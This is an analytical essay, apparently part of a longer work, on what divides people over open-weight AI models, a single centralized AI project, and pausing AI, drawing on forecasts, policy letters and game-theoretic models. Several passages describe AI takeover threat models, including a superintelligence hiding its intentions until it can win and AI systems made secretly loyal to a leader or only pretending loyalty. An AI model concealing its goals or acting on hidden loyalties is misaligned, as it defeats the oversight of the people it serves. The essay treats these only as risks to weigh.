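Few surveys about AI risk ask about open weights, but in the summer of 2026 many companies and writers took public positions on them. They were responding to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone could download. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered responses, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

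On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, led the effort. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not signed. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about the dangers that worried him.

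Both sides opposed a ban but differed over what to do instead. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests waiting for evidence of harm before restricting anything.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, signed the letter, and *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* by its chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), explained why. In August the blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Open Questions On Open Weights* for Astral Codex Ten, in which he said he was neutral. The table shows how each of the four texts treats the three dangers.

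| | Outcomes it calls bad | Effect of release on misuse | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on concentration of power | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Cyberattacks, dependence on a few providers, lost American leadership | A real risk, but openness helps defenders | Not mentioned | Reduces it | Biological weapons |
| Amodei | Permanent military superiority for an authoritarian state, deep repression, cyber and biological attacks, misaligned AI | May increase it | May make alignment problems more dangerous | Irrelevant to the authoritarian threat | Whether American AI companies could become too powerful |
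| Krikorian | Closed labs controlling software that everyone depends on | Adds little, since closed labs can cut off only their own customers | Not mentioned | Reduces it, if the software around the model is open too | How bad the worst misuse could be |
| Alexander | Hacking, terrorism, takeover, dependence on AI companies | Increases it | Limited while open models trail closed ones | Reduces it | What a later ban could do about copies already downloaded |

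### Attackers and defenders

The letter and Amodei both warn of cyberattacks by people using AI. The letter predicts that open models will help defenders, who can detect and rehearse attacks only with systems as capable as the attackers'. It also predicts that many teams will find and fix more weaknesses than a few would. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

Amodei's main example is biology, which the letter never mentions. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case, as vaccines did during the COVID pandemic. His forecast and the letter's could both be right, because a company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of learning about it, but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. If the signatories and Amodei gave separate forecasts for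 cyberattacks and pathogens, they might find they disagree less than their statements suggest.

For cyberattacks, the effect of releasing a model's weights depends partly on what defenders could use if the company kept the model closed. A bank that can rent a closed model gains less from a release than a criminal whose account the developer would shut down. But a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company may need a model it can run itself. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute, Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

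Amodei says rigorous testing before release should settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Tests can show how a model would help an attacker, and perhaps how many flaws it finds for a defender, but not how many hospitals will install the fixes.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Biology is the one area where researchers have asked experts for something close to the conditional forecasts that a swap calculation needs. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked for estimates for scenarios in which language models had various abilities and governments had adopted various safeguards.

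| Scenario | Median expert forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk in the influenza scenario. Cutting the probability by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, and many more if the typical epidemic killed millions.

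These figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping weights closed. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the safeguards as a package. Developers would have to keep frontier models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about open weights, if one attributes nearly all the benefit to screening and the other attributes it to closed models.

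The study's 1.5 percent forecast is also hard to apply today. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers' own test showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts after o3's result, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the two surveys involved different groups and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that people expected a high test score to raise the risk more when the score was hypothetical.

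The second survey accompanied a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed, which resembled the situation after an open release. In that group, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent with the models and 12 percent without them.

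After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the forecasts converged noticeably. By contrast, the skeptics and concerned forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing about extinction in 2023 barely changed their forecasts. The biology forecasters had an experiment to learn from, but they also saw each other's answers, which may explain some of the convergence.

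The trial doesn't show that newer models are harmless. The forecasters raised their median estimate for an outbreak to 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could enable people with little training to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. People who have read both studies can still disagree about whether the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting the public. Another laboratory trial with current models would help settle that.

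All these forecasts concern an epidemic that would kill far fewer people than a tenth of humanity, the institute's threshold for a catastrophe in its 2022 tournament. A funder who cares only about existential risk might therefore ignore most of the difference between 0.4 and 1.25 percent, but a health minister would not.

### Harm compared with what is already available

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds. If a released model explains how to culture a virus, but a textbook and last year's open models already do, the explanation adds little risk.

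Krikorian makes a similar argument about the ability to cut users off. Developers of closed models can revoke a customer's access, but he says the people Amodei fears were never customers. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosts two million open ones, and many run on a laptop. This argument is persuasive for a model no better than those already online, but less so for a much stronger one. Criminals would presumably like to use the best model available, and if its developer keeps blocking them, they have to use whatever they can download.

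How much worse that would be depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Alexander puts the overall lag at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years.

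Both sides can cite the short lag between closed and open models. Supporters of release can argue that keeping a model closed delays attackers by only half a year, while opponents can argue that half a year is long enough to patch the flaws the closed model finds. Alexander applies the second argument to AI takeover, reasoning that if the closed models are aligned when a dangerous open one appears, people will have had six months to use them to prepare. Six months would help much less against a pathogen if Amodei is right that defenses take years.

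The lag also depends on policy. Amodei thinks distillation brings Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, so a successful crackdown on distillation should lengthen the lag. Someone who assumes a fixed lag when judging that crackdown would miss one of its main effects.

In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published rules that start from a version of marginal risk. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, describes them from copies that readers had saved, because the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day later. The company would test each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, without the safeguards that protect its online service. It would then assign the model one of three levels in each area:

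- **L1:** weaker than the strongest existing open model. DeepSeek can release the weights after routine checks.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open model but behind the frontier. The company must first analyze whether the model would cross certain red lines.
- **L3:** at or beyond the frontier. DeepSeek will not release the weights unless that analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety.

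Under these rules, each new release by a competitor can make DeepSeek's next release easier. A model that counts as L2 in January may count as L1 in July if somebody else has released a stronger one in between, even though it is no less dangerous.

### Whether restrictions would reach China

Amodei and Krikorian agree more than their reputations suggest. Both think an American ban on open weights would miss the people most likely to cause harm. Krikorian adds that most of the labs releasing powerful open models are outside Washington's reach, and he doubts that the government has any way to restrain them. Amodei thinks it has two, because Chinese developers depend on American chips and on distilling American models. He also wants safety testing to be global and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

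Their disagreement is therefore about whether indirect restrictions would work. Four years of export controls did not prevent Kimi K3. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tried to close one gap in November 2026 by requiring overseas data centers that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify the end users of their chips. Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong, told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that the rule would slow Chinese AI firms but give the whole Chinese market to domestic chipmakers. Those chipmakers can't yet meet demand, though another analyst thought this could start to change in 2027. The controls may lengthen the lag now and shorten it later, so someone's view of them could depend on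 when they expect the dangerous models to arrive.

Beijing could also restrict releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control in a July speech, and concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance them. Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. These announcements weaken the argument that Chinese labs will release everything regardless of what America does. But they are voluntary, and a company can quickly retract one, as DeepSeek's withdrawn document shows.

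### Waiting for a smaller disaster

Alexander accepts the main concerns of both sides. He thinks open weights could determine whether people own the AI they depend on or live under the rules of a few corporations. He also expects criminals to use open models for hacking and perhaps terrorism. He stays neutral on open weights mainly because he expects governments to act after the first small disaster.

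Alexander's rule is to put political effort into prevention only when waiting for a first warning would be too late. He thinks takeover meets that condition because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Hacking doesn't, because he expects that criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then ban open models, long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is the harder case. He notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and he expects AI to make their attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He predicts that somebody will kill two people with AI-assisted anthrax and that governments will panic.

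He acknowledges the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the two stages. A simple model shows how much depends on the numbers. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of *r* per year, and AI takes *T* years to get from the first stage to the second, the chance of no warning is

*e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>.

With a gap of one year, that is about 61 percent if there is one attempt every two years and about 14 percent if there are two attempts a year. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would bring the figure closer to 14 percent. He also thinks hacking alone may alarm governments enough to act.

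A warning also has to come while the models in circulation are still weak, because a ban can't recall models that have already been released. If the open models of 2027 can help someone double the deaths from an anthrax letter, a ban that year would probably work. But if a single release gives attackers most of the help they need to cause a pandemic, a ban after it would be too late. Alexander cites COVID as evidence that governments react strongly to disasters, but they did so only after the virus had begun to spread around the world.

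His neutrality is about what to campaign for. He thinks open weights probably can't last, and he expects a fight against them now to use up the safety movement's goodwill and fail anyway. Someone who shared all his forecasts about hacking, pathogens and governments could still join the campaign because they thought it could succeed. The two would disagree about politics while judging catastrophe the same way.

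### Misuse against dependence

People would still disagree about open weights even if they accepted the same forecasts. Suppose they all agreed that allowing open releases would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people by 0.2 percentage points, or 200 deaths a year on average, and would prevent three companies from controlling the AI that everyone uses at work. Some would accept those deaths to avoid depending on three companies, while others would think it outrageous to ask. As with Ana and Ben, further study of viruses would not resolve their disagreement.

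People who disagree about open weights would need to say what kind of dependence they mean before treating the dispute as a clash of values. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom Newsroom America cites, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The July letter also warns of AI in "a few hands", but it mostly describes high prices, a lack of competition and customers who can't leave their supplier. Krikorian has a similar fear about the software that connects a model to a user's files and accounts. He compares it to tractors whose owners can't repair them because the manufacturer controls the code. Amodei fears an authoritarian government with permanent military superiority.

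The outcomes people call "concentration of power" range from an expensive contract to the permanent loss of political freedom, and open weights might prevent one without affecting another. A business that can download a model can leave its supplier, but a citizen with the same model may still be helpless against a state with ten thousand times as many chips. Two people could endorse open weights "to prevent concentration of power" with different outcomes in mind, and the badness weights they give those outcomes could differ a hundredfold.

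The letter and Amodei also agree that the United States should lead, though neither defends this value at length. They disagree about whether open models or chip controls would keep it ahead. A reader in Brazil or India who doesn't want to depend on American companies or the American government might support open weights even if both sides' forecasts about China were correct.

### Commercial interest

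Companies can also hold positions because those positions make money. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, suggested that Anthropic was reluctant to sign because open models compete with its business. The Next Web also quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who accused the company of wanting to cripple open source. Krikorian says open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the revenue, so a closed developer has a lot to lose.

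But this is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's refusal than it seems. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, and they signed. They gave up little by signing, because the letter asks policymakers to act and doesn't commit any company to releasing a model. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the support was genuine. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. Other signatories benefit more obviously from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and hundreds of startups would rather download one than pay for access.

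Krikorian also observes that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time that models became cheap. But he himself reports that Amodei warned Congress about advanced open-source AI three years earlier, so the timing fits poorly in Anthropic's case. Amodei's proposals are also mixed evidence, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic itself.

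Executives may also sincerely come to believe what suits their company, much as people's views on climate change may follow their group's. A position that goes against a company's interests is better evidence of what its leaders believe. Anthropic's refusal set it against nearly the whole industry before a possible stock market listing, so it is stronger evidence than OpenAI's signature. The evidence would be stronger still if a company that sells open models withheld its best one after a bad test result.

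## What divides people over a single centralized AI project

A centralized project would gather capable AI in one place instead of spreading it widely through open weights. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how such a project might work. The government would use emergency economic powers to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. They think this would be a mistake because China wouldn't wait for the result. Other people want a project run by several governments.

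### Two chains of predictions

Supporters of a merger expect it to reduce racing, tighten security and give inspectors only one developer to watch. They can also appeal to the "unilateralist's curse", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies to AI. When several developers each decide whether a system is safe, the least cautious one can determine the outcome for everybody. If five companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 percent. A single project with equally good judgment would have only a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, but it would have no competitor to point it out.

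Opponents accept parts of this but expect other effects to outweigh them. The table sets out where the two arguments collide.

| Link | Case for merging | Case against | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing among American developers | It ends, which leaves more time for safety | Regulation could slow it anyway, and rivals also compete on safety | Forecast |
| Race with China | A longer lead lets the US slow down later | China speeds up or attacks the project | Forecast |
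| Theft | One project is easier to guard | One project attracts more serious attacks | Forecast |
| Checks on those in charge | Officials can supervise one project closely | Nobody outside has the systems or skills to expose or resist them | Forecast |
| Duration of any dictatorship | Opponents could still remove it | AI could keep it in power indefinitely | Forecast |
| What to avoid most | Takeover and misuse | Lasting dictatorship, if it is nearly as bad | Badness |

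Five of the six links are forecasts, but as with the podcast arguments, a count doesn't show which disagreement keeps two people apart.

### Whether a merger would speed up the race

A merger would pool American chips, which could speed up American development and lengthen the lead over China. Forethought points out that a longer lead could reduce racing, because the leading country could slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly suggested in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment.

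This might not work. The project could be bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If politicians had promoted the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to announce a pause just as the project pulled ahead. Forethought's best guess is that the race between the US and China would intensify.

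Views on a single project depend heavily on what people think China is already doing. Rendall and his colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. If they are right, a merger could do more harm, because it could start a race that hasn't begun. Someone who thinks China is already going as fast as it can has less reason to worry about provoking it. Public behavior is limited evidence, because a government with a secret project would also avoid talking about it.

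Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. But if Chinese leaders believe this too, they have a strong reason to interfere. If their spies can steal the project's work, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China may attack before the project is finished. China might not interfere if it didn't recognize the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, though enormous data centers are hard to hide. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

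They conclude that neither country would want to race if it trusted the other not to. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if neither races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to one in two, and if it were worth more than 10, the government would race whatever it expected the other to do. So predicting how Beijing would respond to a merger partly means predicting how much its leaders want to dominate, which for an American voter is a factual question about someone else's values.

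The effect of Chinese retaliation also depends on its form. Successful sabotage could delay superintelligence and so reduce the risk of takeover, but if China sped up its own AI development, the risk would probably rise. Two people who both predict that "China will retaliate" may therefore expect opposite effects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable a threatening project, first by tampering with its training or hacking its cooling systems, and in the extreme by bombing its data centers. They call this threat "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's computing project unless the project was visibly close to superintelligence.

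People who share a definition of catastrophe can still disagree about centralizing AI development. In an invented example, Rosa and Felix both count only AI takeover as a catastrophe, and both expect a merger to lower the risk by 2 percentage points by ending competition among American companies. Rosa expects the longer lead over China to lower it by another point, for a total reduction of 3 points. Felix expects China to speed up and the American project to do the same in response, which adds 3 points, for a net increase of 1 point. Rosa therefore supports the merger and Felix opposes it.

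### Whether one project would be harder to steal from

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could use the government's best protection. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project might be more exposed than several small ones. It would also be a more tempting target and might be attacked before its defenses were ready. Forethought thinks the government could probably protect several companies well enough, but acknowledges it might be wrong about this.

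Its most useful point is that a merger's effect on the risk of theft could depend on the thief. Stronger defenses would stop many criminals and smaller states. China has far more resources and would have a stronger motive to break in after a merger, so the risk of Chinese theft might not fall. A merger could therefore reduce misuse without protecting the American lead, and someone who supports it mainly to stay ahead of China would gain much less from it than someone who fears terrorists.

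A single project might not keep its work secret, since even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under strict secrecy, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman add that isolated computers and constant surveillance might discourage the best researchers from joining. Putting the whole project in one place would also make it easier to destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors considered burying the data centers but estimate that construction would take three to five times as long.

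### Who could stop the people in charge

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this check on power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could order its systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and later generations could carry that loyalty into the military. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack the army's robots or plan a seizure of power.

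Having several developers makes each of these harder, partly because competitors have a commercial reason to expose each other's secret loyalties and to sell their own best systems. But the coup report describes the danger as serious even with several companies, and its main recommendations, such as auditing for secret loyalties and buying military AI from more than one supplier, don't depend on preventing a merger.

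Supporters of a merger can reply that Congress could cut a public project's budget, question its managers and send in inspectors, which is more than it can do with a private company. Whether that would be enough depends on how officials behave under pressure. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president orders the whole executive branch to use AI systems that put his instructions first. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let him proceed. In another, the military rushes robot soldiers into service without deciding whether they should obey the law or the president when the two conflict.

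Forethought doubts that written limits would hold as well as competition does, because a company has to compete to survive, while a government can change its own rules. The coup report offers somewhat more hope for rules. It suggests that leaders may only consider seizing power when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could work by preventing such opportunities.

People who fear only AI takeover also have a reason to care about these checks. A leader might stage a coup using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the systems might later take power for themselves. A merger that made coups easier could therefore also make AI takeover more likely.

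### How bad a dictatorship would be

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the forecasts are fixed and the decision depends on how bad each outcome is judged to be. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. They assume that a government concerned with its own survival would consider loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it would go ahead.

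If the whole 20 percent is Chinese dominance, anyone who considers that less than half as bad as losing control should hold back. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would have considered it far less than half as bad. When physicists worried that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues report that he put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and 10 percent is over 30,000 times that. People who used the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" ranked the outcomes the other way.

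A strong fear of dictatorship can support either racing or holding back, though, depending on whether a person expects the dictatorship to be Chinese or American. In the same example, the United States keeps control of its system 90 percent of the time. If there is more than a one in nine chance that the people running it would then set up a dictatorship as bad as Chinese rule, racing is worse than holding back, even for someone who considers either dictatorship as bad as extinction.

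The same thing can happen with a merger. Suppose that the takeover in Rosa's forecasts would kill everyone, and so has a badness weight of 100, and that a merger would also raise the risk of a lasting dictatorship by 4 points. Given her forecasts, the merger is the better choice only if dictatorship has a weight below 75. Someone who gives it 50 would support the merger and someone who gives it 90 would oppose it, even though they agree on every probability.

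Forethought leans against merging AI projects because of the risk from concentrated power, but says this is very uncertain. It also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people do, and hasn't modeled the trade-off between the two risks. A reader who thinks AI takeover is much more likely, and that a merger would reduce that risk by a fair amount, could accept Forethought's account of dictatorship and still favor merging.

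### What governments have done

By early October 2026 the US government had gained influence over AI developers without merging them. Internet Governance Project (2026) describes a June 2 executive order that asked companies to give federal agencies access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the restriction on June 30.

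On October 4 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump had earlier said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, but it is a task force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it won't operate as a research laboratory.

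The companies still train their own models and compete with one another, so none of this amounts to centralization. Forethought counts closer ties between developers and the government among the dangers of a merger, but those ties can grow without one. The June episode shows that having several companies doesn't by itself protect any of them from the executive branch. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and Clayton has already endorsed one premise of the case for racing, saying "The risk of not being first is high" in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

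An international project is further off. In January 2026, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* collected papers on governments developing AGI together. One of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. The papers are unfinished research notes, and Forethought doesn't plan to continue most of the work. Trump said on September 29 that he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, so a project that included China looked especially unlikely.

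### What the Manhattan Project and CERN can show

Nobody has merged an industry like AI before, so both sides cite a few older projects as precedents. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can concentrate talent and money quickly. Hendrycks and his co-authors put its cost at about 0.4 percent of American GDP. But it built a weapon for one customer in wartime, while an AI merger would have to absorb rival companies that already sell to millions of people.

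The Manhattan Project also continued after Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, surrendered. This fits the worry that a project created to win a race is hard to stop, but it isn't strong evidence because the United States was still at war with Japan.

Advocates of an international project often compare it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN shows that governments can share expensive research for decades, but its discoveries don't give any member a military advantage. A closer comparison may be the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Rendall and colleagues expect a joint AI project to face some of the same obstacles. But one failed negotiation at the start of the Cold War can't establish how likely a similar plan is to fail today.

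War games provide a little more evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite one in which countries that were losing a race for advanced AI regularly resorted to military conflict. But the players' choices had no real consequences, and the designers had to make assumptions about what AI could do.

Some links are easier to test than others. Government hackers could attack both a well-guarded company and a national laboratory and compare the results. Researchers could track whether Chinese spending on AI rises after American announcements, though they would have to rule out other causes. It would be much harder to test whether courts would restrain a president who controlled superintelligence, and the result would come too late to inform the decision to centralize.

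### Specifying the project

People who argue about centralization may be picturing different projects. One might imagine a secret laboratory that answers only to the president, and another a public body under strict limits. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters much more than whether there is one project or several. It suggests a single project that would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

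Suppose safeguards like these would reduce the added risk of dictatorship from 4 points to 1 and change nothing else. The table shows how much a merger would change expected harm, so a negative number counts in favor of merging. The names Rosa and Felix now refer only to their forecasts about the race.

| | Dictatorship weighted 50 | Dictatorship weighted 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's forecasts, no safeguards | −100 | +60 |
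| Rosa's forecasts, with safeguards | −250 | −210 |
| Felix's forecasts, no safeguards | +300 | +460 |
| Felix's forecasts, with safeguards | +150 | +190 |

Among people who share Rosa's forecasts, the safeguards end the dispute over policy. These people still disagree about how bad a dictatorship would be, but they no longer have to settle that question before choosing a policy. For people who share Felix's forecasts, the safeguards make the merger less harmful but still not worthwhile, because the problem with China remains.

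China would have less reason to race against or sabotage an international project if it were a full member, so Felix might drop his main objection. He would then have to predict whether the members would cheat, and whether a body with a worldwide monopoly on superintelligence would stay accountable to anyone.

The case for a specified design also depends on whether its safeguards would be adopted and would hold politically. Someone who uses Rosa's forecasts, gives dictatorship a weight of 90 and likes the plan on paper should still oppose a merger unless she thinks there is at least a 22 percent chance that both will happen. Forethought cautions that a government capable of running one project well would probably also be good at regulating several, so it isn't fair to compare an ideal merger with badly regulated competition.

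For keeping several projects, Forethought suggests requiring each one to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. In both of its designs, one institution would control the most dangerous step and several companies would sell the results. Supporters and opponents of centralization could each accept one of these designs and find that they disagree less about catastrophe than about whether the government or the companies should do the training.

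## What divides people over a pause

Forethought suggested a central body that can approve new training runs. Such a body could also refuse them, and people who agree that someone should have that power may disagree about whether to use it. With several models of the benefits and harms of a pause, a reader can change one assumption at a time and see whether changing a value or changing a forecast reverses the conclusion.

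### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. (The figures here come from this working paper. Jones published the final version in 2024.)

In his first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth *g* and costs *δ* × *v*, so society should stop when

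*v* = *g* / *δ*.

For an average American, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 by a typical estimate and consumption is around $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another raise.

How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit. The table shows the best choice if the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year.

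| | Extinction risk of 1% a year | Extinction risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | Run it for 40 years, total risk 33% | Never start |
| *γ* = 2 | Run it for 4.5 years, total risk 4% | Never start |
| *γ* = 3 | Run it for 2.4 years, total risk 2% | Never start |

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. With *γ* at 1, consumption must grow 55-fold to get there, and with *γ* at 2 it must grow by 57 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 2 percent.

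In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − *U*<sub>0</sub> / *U*<sub>AI</sub>,

where *U*<sub>0</sub> is the total well-being people can expect without the AI and *U*<sub>AI</sub> is the total if they adopt it and survive. With *γ* at 2, Jones's assumptions make *U*<sub>0</sub> worth 325 years of today's consumption per person. Growth of 10 percent a year raises that to only 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350, because of the ceiling. Growth of 10 percent combined with a halved death rate raises it to 458, since extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

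| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Suppose two people both put the risk at 10 percent and expect fast growth but no medical breakthrough. The one whose *γ* is close to 1 should adopt the AI, and the one whose *γ* is 2 should refuse it. They disagree about values, specifically how much extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty. But a different forecast could also change the second person's decision, because she would adopt the AI if she expected it to halve the death rate.

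Income can divide people too. Someone with a *γ* of 2 who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of only 2.5, so in the first model she should start running even the AI with a 2 percent yearly risk. She could agree with a richer neighbor about every probability and about how wealth affects well-being but still want the opposite policy, because she has more to gain.

Jones's calculations compare using the AI with not using it, but he acknowledges that waiting until it is safer may be better than either. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to cover pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, an error in the code had caused the analysis to miss some cases in which a pause is the best choice.

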